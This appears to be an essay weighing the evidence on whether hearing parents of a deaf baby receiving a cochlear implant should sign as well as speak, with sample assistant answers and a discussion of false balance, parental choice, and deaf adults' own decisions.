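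Hearing children usually master their first language by about age five. A deaf child who cannot fully take in any language during those years risks language deprivation. The main evidence for this harm comes from deaf people, because almost every hearing child grows up surrounded by a language they can hear. According to *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* (2025), studies of deaf signers show that late access to language can have lifelong effects.

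*An approach designed to fail deaf children and their parents* (Humphries, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) links language deprivation to poorer memory, number skills and reading, and to unemployment and bad health in adulthood. The article is a review that argues for signing, and many of these links are only correlations. It infers the link to unemployment from figures for deaf people in general, who also face prejudice from employers. Its central claim, that a deaf child needs early access to a language she can take in, is much safer, and implant specialists who favour speech also make it.

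The risk to this baby is harder to estimate. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation for Young Deaf, DeafBlind, DeafDisabled* quotes an estimate that perhaps 70% of deaf children are deprived of language. The association counts any lack of age-appropriate skill, however mild, as deprivation, and the figure is not specific to children with implants. *Predictive Processing in Sentence Reading* (2026) cites reports that more than half of children who get an implant by age five match their hearing peers in vocabulary, storytelling and verbal reasoning. The baby's chances with speech are therefore probably better than the 70% figure suggests, but success is far from certain.

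### The evidence for speech alone

The most influential study on this side is *Early sign language exposure and cochlear implantation benefits* (Geers, Mitchell and colleagues, 2017), which followed 97 American children who had received implants by the age of three. It compared children whose parents had never signed at home, had signed for a short time, or had signed for three years or more. Near the end of elementary school, over 70% of the children whose parents never signed had age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those with the longest exposure to signing. The first group's speech was also more intelligible (70% on average, against 51%), and they read better in the later grades.

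"Age-appropriate" here means no more than one standard deviation below the average for hearing children, a level that about 84% of hearing children reach. The share of the non-signing group that reached this level came fairly close to 84%, but slowly. Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019), in *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech*, point out that 49% of the group were below it between the ages of five and seven. A child who catches up at ten has spent the first years of school without a full command of any language.

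Families chose whether to sign, so the groups may have differed from the start. *Methodological Concerns Suspend Interpretations* (Martin, Napoli and Smith, 2017) lists gaps of 69% against 50% on a measure of mothers' education and 32% against 43% for family incomes below $50,000. The children who went on signing were also much worse at perceiving sound before they got their implants. Geers and colleagues reported no significant differences in background, but with about 32 children in a group, the education gap would have to be roughly 24 percentage points to be significant. Groups this small also make the main result imprecise. The 31-point gap in spoken language is unlikely to be chance, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 54 points.

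Parents may also keep signing because speech is going badly. Suppose signing has no effect, 60% of children with implants learn to speak well, and 100 families sign at first. Suppose also that 45 of the 60 families whose children speak well stop signing, but only 10 of the other 40 do. Of the 45 families still signing, 15 will have children who speak well, or 33%. The rate among families who never signed will be 60%, so signing will look harmful.

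This explanation predicts that the children whose parents stopped signing early should do best of all, since 45 of those 55 (82%) speak well. But by the later grades they scored below the children who had never signed, a problem the critics do not mention. Signing may have held them back a little, or the non-signing group may have lost some of its weaker speakers. Martin and colleagues note that 40 eligible children were left out for lack of follow-up data, and that the study included no families who took up signing after the implant. If such families existed and dropped out, the remaining non-signing children would look better than they should.

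In another letter to the same journal, Caselli, Hall and Lillo-Martin criticise how the study measured signing. Parents only had to report signing about 10% of the time. The study also combined American Sign Language (ASL), which has its own grammar, with systems that represent English on the hands, and it did not test how well anyone signed. Geers told Samuels that the aim was to meet parents where they are, and that supporters of signing had claimed any amount would help. That is a good reply, because parents today will probably sign much as those in the study did. But it doesn't address whether a child who never speaks well will have another language, which is what matters most to her.

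Hall and colleagues, who support signing, acknowledge three more studies in which children from speech-only homes had the best spoken language. One theory is that signing leads the brain's hearing areas to process visual information. Humphries and colleagues reject it, citing a 2020 study that linked such changes to better speech perception. The spoken-language studies agree, which is some evidence for speech alone, but the families in all of them had chosen how to communicate, so the same bias could affect every result.

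### The evidence for signing as well

Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation*. They compared French-speaking children aged five to seven: children with implants who had seen non-native signing, children with implants who had never signed, and hearing children. The groups were matched on age, sex and social background. Even short-term exposure to signing was associated with better language and memory for speech sounds, and children with extended exposure performed as well as hearing children.

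Matching on social background removes one of the main doubts about the study by Geers and colleagues, but not all of them. Hearing parents who learn a new language for their baby may also talk to her more and miss fewer therapy sessions. Differences between families who sign and families who don't could make signing look harmful in one study and helpful in another.

Imperfect signing seems to slow a deaf child's learning of signs without otherwise changing it much, which may reassure parents who have never signed and worry that doing it badly is useless. *Mechanisms of Vocabulary Acquisition Persist Under Variable Language Experience* (Becker, Pyers and Caselli, 2026) compared the sign vocabularies of 115 young deaf children whose caregivers were deaf signers and 122 whose caregivers were hearing. Most of the hearing caregivers were beginners, according to the Boston University Deaf Center's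 *Early and Accessible is More Important than Perfect*. The children with hearing caregivers knew fewer signs, and especially few rare signs and action signs, but in most other ways the two groups' vocabularies were alike. The study measured only signs, so it cannot show whether signing helps or harms speech.

We have a little evidence on children who get both languages in full. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* describes a study of five children with implants whose deaf parents signed with them. Their English was indistinguishable from that of 20 hearing children from signing homes. This shows that fluent signing does not make good speech impossible. But five children are too few to show how often the two go together, and few hearing parents will sign as well as those parents did.

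Oral schools failed most clearly at teaching reading, but recent evidence on reading is good news for families who choose speech. In January 2026, Vanderbilt Health reported on 47 children with implants, aged eight on average, who had been deaf since before they could talk. Many had typical language and reading comprehension, even though they were poor at telling speech sounds apart and manipulating them. In hearing children, that weakness usually comes with severe reading problems. The children's knowledge of spoken language was the best predictor of how well they read.

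All 47 children communicated mainly through speech, so the study shows that a deaf child can learn to read well without signing, but not whether these children would have read better or worse with it. The children are also not typical, because most wore their implants all day, had help from an early age and had no other disabilities.

Researchers could run a better experiment by offering free signing lessons and visits from a deaf adult to a random half of the families on a waiting list. This would not require forbidding any family to sign, which would be unethical. They could then test every child's speech, signing and reading at ages five and ten. They would compare all the families who got the offer, whether or not they took it up, with all those who did not, so that differences between families who choose to sign and those who don't would not bias the results. No such trial seems to exist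 yet.

### What organisations recommend

In 2015 an American medical journal put almost exactly this couple's question to a panel. Mellon, Niparko and colleagues disagreed in *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?* Nancy Mellon had founded a school that teaches deaf and hearing children together through speech, and John Niparko headed a university department of ear, nose and throat medicine. Both thought a short period of signing before the implant could do no harm and might help, but they wanted parents to shift to speech immediately after it. Two other contributors, Donna Jo Napoli and Theresa Handley, recommended signing and speech together, and added that daily speech training is at least as much work for parents as learning to sign.

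Medical advice has since moved towards signing, though not everywhere. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Supporting the language development of deaf and hard of hearing children* (2026) tells doctors to recommend signing in the first six months whatever the family's goals, and to present it as an addition to speech. It says children who get an implant by their first birthday tend to do better with speech. The Canadian Audiologist's *Spoken Language vs Sign Language* warns that some parents are still told signing is unnecessary or even harmful.

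In 2023, the American Academy of Pediatrics presented ASL as a way to prevent language deprivation. The American Cochlear Implant Alliance, which promotes access to implants, objected. HearingTracker's *ACI Alliance Urges American Academy of Pediatrics to Withdraw Report* gives the Alliance's reasons: learning ASL may take parents two years or more, many families have neither the time nor the money, and few studies have followed children whose hearing parents use ASL as their main language. The Alliance is right about the shortage of studies. Becker and colleagues fill a small part of that gap, but they did not measure speech.

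Deaf organisations are firmer. In *Sign Language Deprivation*, the Canadian Association of the Deaf (CAD-ASC) says that every deaf child has a right to sign language from birth, or from when someone first suspects deafness. Even the association named after Alexander Graham Bell no longer opposes signing. In *American Sign Language* (2008), it supports families who choose speech but says it does not advocate against learning ASL if parents want it.

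### Three possible answers

An assistant that repeated the advice of a speech-focused clinic might write:

> A little signing before the implant is fine. Once the implant is switched on, it's better to concentrate on talking and listening. Children whose parents keep signing for years tend to speak less clearly, and the early years are the best time to learn speech.

One that repeated the position of deaf organisations might write:

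> No, I'd start signing today. Your daughter has a right to a language she can fully understand, and an implant can't guarantee her one. If you wait to see whether speech works, you risk lasting harm. A deaf association can put you in touch with a teacher and with other families.

A third assistant might write:

> No, you don't need to avoid signing, and I'd start now. Specialists agree that your daughter needs a language she can take in from the beginning. Until the implant is on, that means signing. They also agree that the implant will work best if you talk with her a lot and keep up her therapy. They disagree about signing after the implant. Some implant specialists advise against it, because children who signed for years spoke less well on average in several studies. Deaf organisations and many language researchers advise continuing, because some children never do well with speech and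 nobody can tell in advance which. They add that parents in those studies may have kept signing because speech was going badly. A 2026 guide for children's doctors also recommends signing. You can stop signing whenever you like, but a late start is hard to make up for, and so is a delayed implant. I'd do both, and ask for regular tests of her speech and signing. Is there anyone near you who could teach you?

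The first answer is easy to follow and close to what Mellon and Niparko recommend, but it gives parents no plan for a child who struggles. Peter Hauser, a deaf neuropsychologist whom Samuels interviewed, says professionals are often too optimistic about speech, and by the time they suggest signing it may be too late. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* (2016) supports this worry. It found that deaf pupils' grasp of ASL grammar and ability to reason by analogy depended partly on how early they learned to sign, so signing is a poor plan to fall back on later.

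The second answer protects the child from the worst outcome. But it leaves out the evidence that speech-only children spoke better, and parents who find that evidence later may stop trusting the assistant about everything else. It also leaves out how much work the implant will need.

Which advice is best for children as a group depends on how many would gain a full language from signing and how many would speak less well because of it, and nobody knows either number. Suppose that 30 of 100 children with implants will never speak well. If signing gives 20 of them a full language but holds back the speech of 10 other children, it is clearly worth doing, because having no full language is much worse than speaking less clearly. If parents sign so little that it helps only 2 of the 30, but it still holds back the other 10, signing is worth doing only if going without a full language is more than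 five times as bad as weaker speech. That may well be true, but the benefit depends heavily on the signing a child actually sees, which is why the third answer ends with the question of who could teach the parents.

### Is the third answer falsely balanced?

False balance means presenting two views as roughly equal when the evidence clearly favours one. A deaf critic could say that the third answer does this by presenting a new version of oralism as worth considering. No assistant should tell parents only that some people support measles vaccination and others oppose it.

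The charge of false balance is easier to judge one claim at a time. The third answer gives only one side on whether babies need a language early and whether signing before the implant is safe. It describes a dispute only about whether to continue signing afterwards, where the studies point in different directions and none has a fair comparison. It still makes a recommendation on that question, because late signing is harder to put right than early signing, and this reason does not depend on settling the dispute. Vaccination differs because fair comparisons exist and overwhelmingly support one side. If a trial of free signing lessons gave an equally clear result, it would be false balance for an assistant to keep describing the old dispute.

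Parents need to know both how likely speech is to fail and how bad it would be if it did. An implant surgeon could object that deaf organisations don't know how well the latest implants will work for a baby, and that many of their members grew up before implants were common. But deaf adults can tell parents more than surgeons can about how bad it is when speech fails, because they know what it is like to guess what people are saying at the dinner table, or to discover a full language at fifteen.

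Counting papers or organisations would not help much, because the same people wrote much of the work that favours signing, which makes that side look larger than it is. Napoli co-wrote one of the letters criticising Geers and colleagues, a contribution to the 2015 panel and the review by Humphries and colleagues. Caselli co-wrote another of the letters, the article by Hall and colleagues and the 2026 vocabulary study. This overlap would count against that side on the check for independence, while the implant alliance's mission raises a question about its interests. An assistant therefore helps parents more by giving them each side's reasons than by telling them how many experts hold each view.

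The parents may read all this and still choose speech alone, perhaps because they have three other children and both work nights. The evidence falls far short of the override threshold, so the assistant should help them carry out their choice well. It can suggest listening games and ask them to agree now on what they will do if their daughter is far behind at age two. It should press harder if they plan to delay the implant and also avoid signing, because that would leave her with no language she can fully take in.

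### When the deaf person is the one deciding

Now suppose a deaf woman of forty, who has signed since childhood, wants help with a letter turning down the implant her doctor recommends. The assistant should write the letter. If she says she is refusing because an implant would make her forget how to sign, the assistant should tell her that it wouldn't. If she says she likes her life as it is, the assistant has nothing to correct and shouldn't lecture her on the benefits of hearing.

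Much of the case for acting early does not apply to her. CAD-ASC stresses that a young deaf child's situation is completely different from that of an adult who already has a language. The woman is not at risk of language deprivation, and she is past the age when an implant could have helped her learn speech as a first language. If she changes her mind at forty-five, she will probably have lost little by waiting. A man who lost his hearing last year is in a different position, because he already knows what speech sounds like and his brain can fill in much of what an implant misses. The assistant should make sure he knows that and leave the decision to him.

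The woman can also decide for herself how much risk is acceptable, and she is the one who will live with the result if she is wrong about what will make her happy. Humphries and colleagues discuss a French study of 5,728 people with implants, 6.85% of whom had complications. The researchers who ran the study called the procedure safe, while Humphries and colleagues call such rates high by anyone's standards. They disagree about how much risk is too much, and she may care more than either group about a quiet evening or about missing a month of work.

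Parents may turn down an operation for themselves for a poor reason or for none, but a decision about their daughter needs a reason that concerns her. Joel Feinberg, who rejected hard paternalism towards adults, argued in 1980 that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that parents should avoid closing off important choices before a child is old enough to make them. Sasha Scambler, a hearing mother on the 2015 panel, reasoned similarly about her deaf son. He had two implants and spoke as well as other children his age, but the family was learning to sign so that he could later choose speech, signing or both. They also needed a way to communicate when he took the implants off or the room was noisy.

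Every upbringing closes off some choices, since time spent on signing lessons can't be spent on something else, but some decisions close off much more than others. A child who doesn't fully learn either a signed or a spoken language may never catch up, whereas one who learns both can still drop one at sixteen.

Deaf parents who sign and decline an implant for their deaf baby are a harder case. Their child will have a full language from birth, so they are not risking language deprivation. But they are deciding for someone else, and their contentment without an implant is not evidence that their child will share it. An assistant should tell them that an early implant gives a child a better chance of learning speech, and that a child with an implant can still learn speech if the family signs at home. It should also accept that they know far more than most doctors about growing up deaf.

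The baby's own wishes should count for more as she grows. Samuels spoke to Grace Kowal, one of the children in the study by Geers and colleagues, who was by then fifteen. Grace had signed as a toddler, went to a school that taught through speech, and did at least as well as her hearing classmates. She said she hoped the study would not persuade parents to stop signing with their children.
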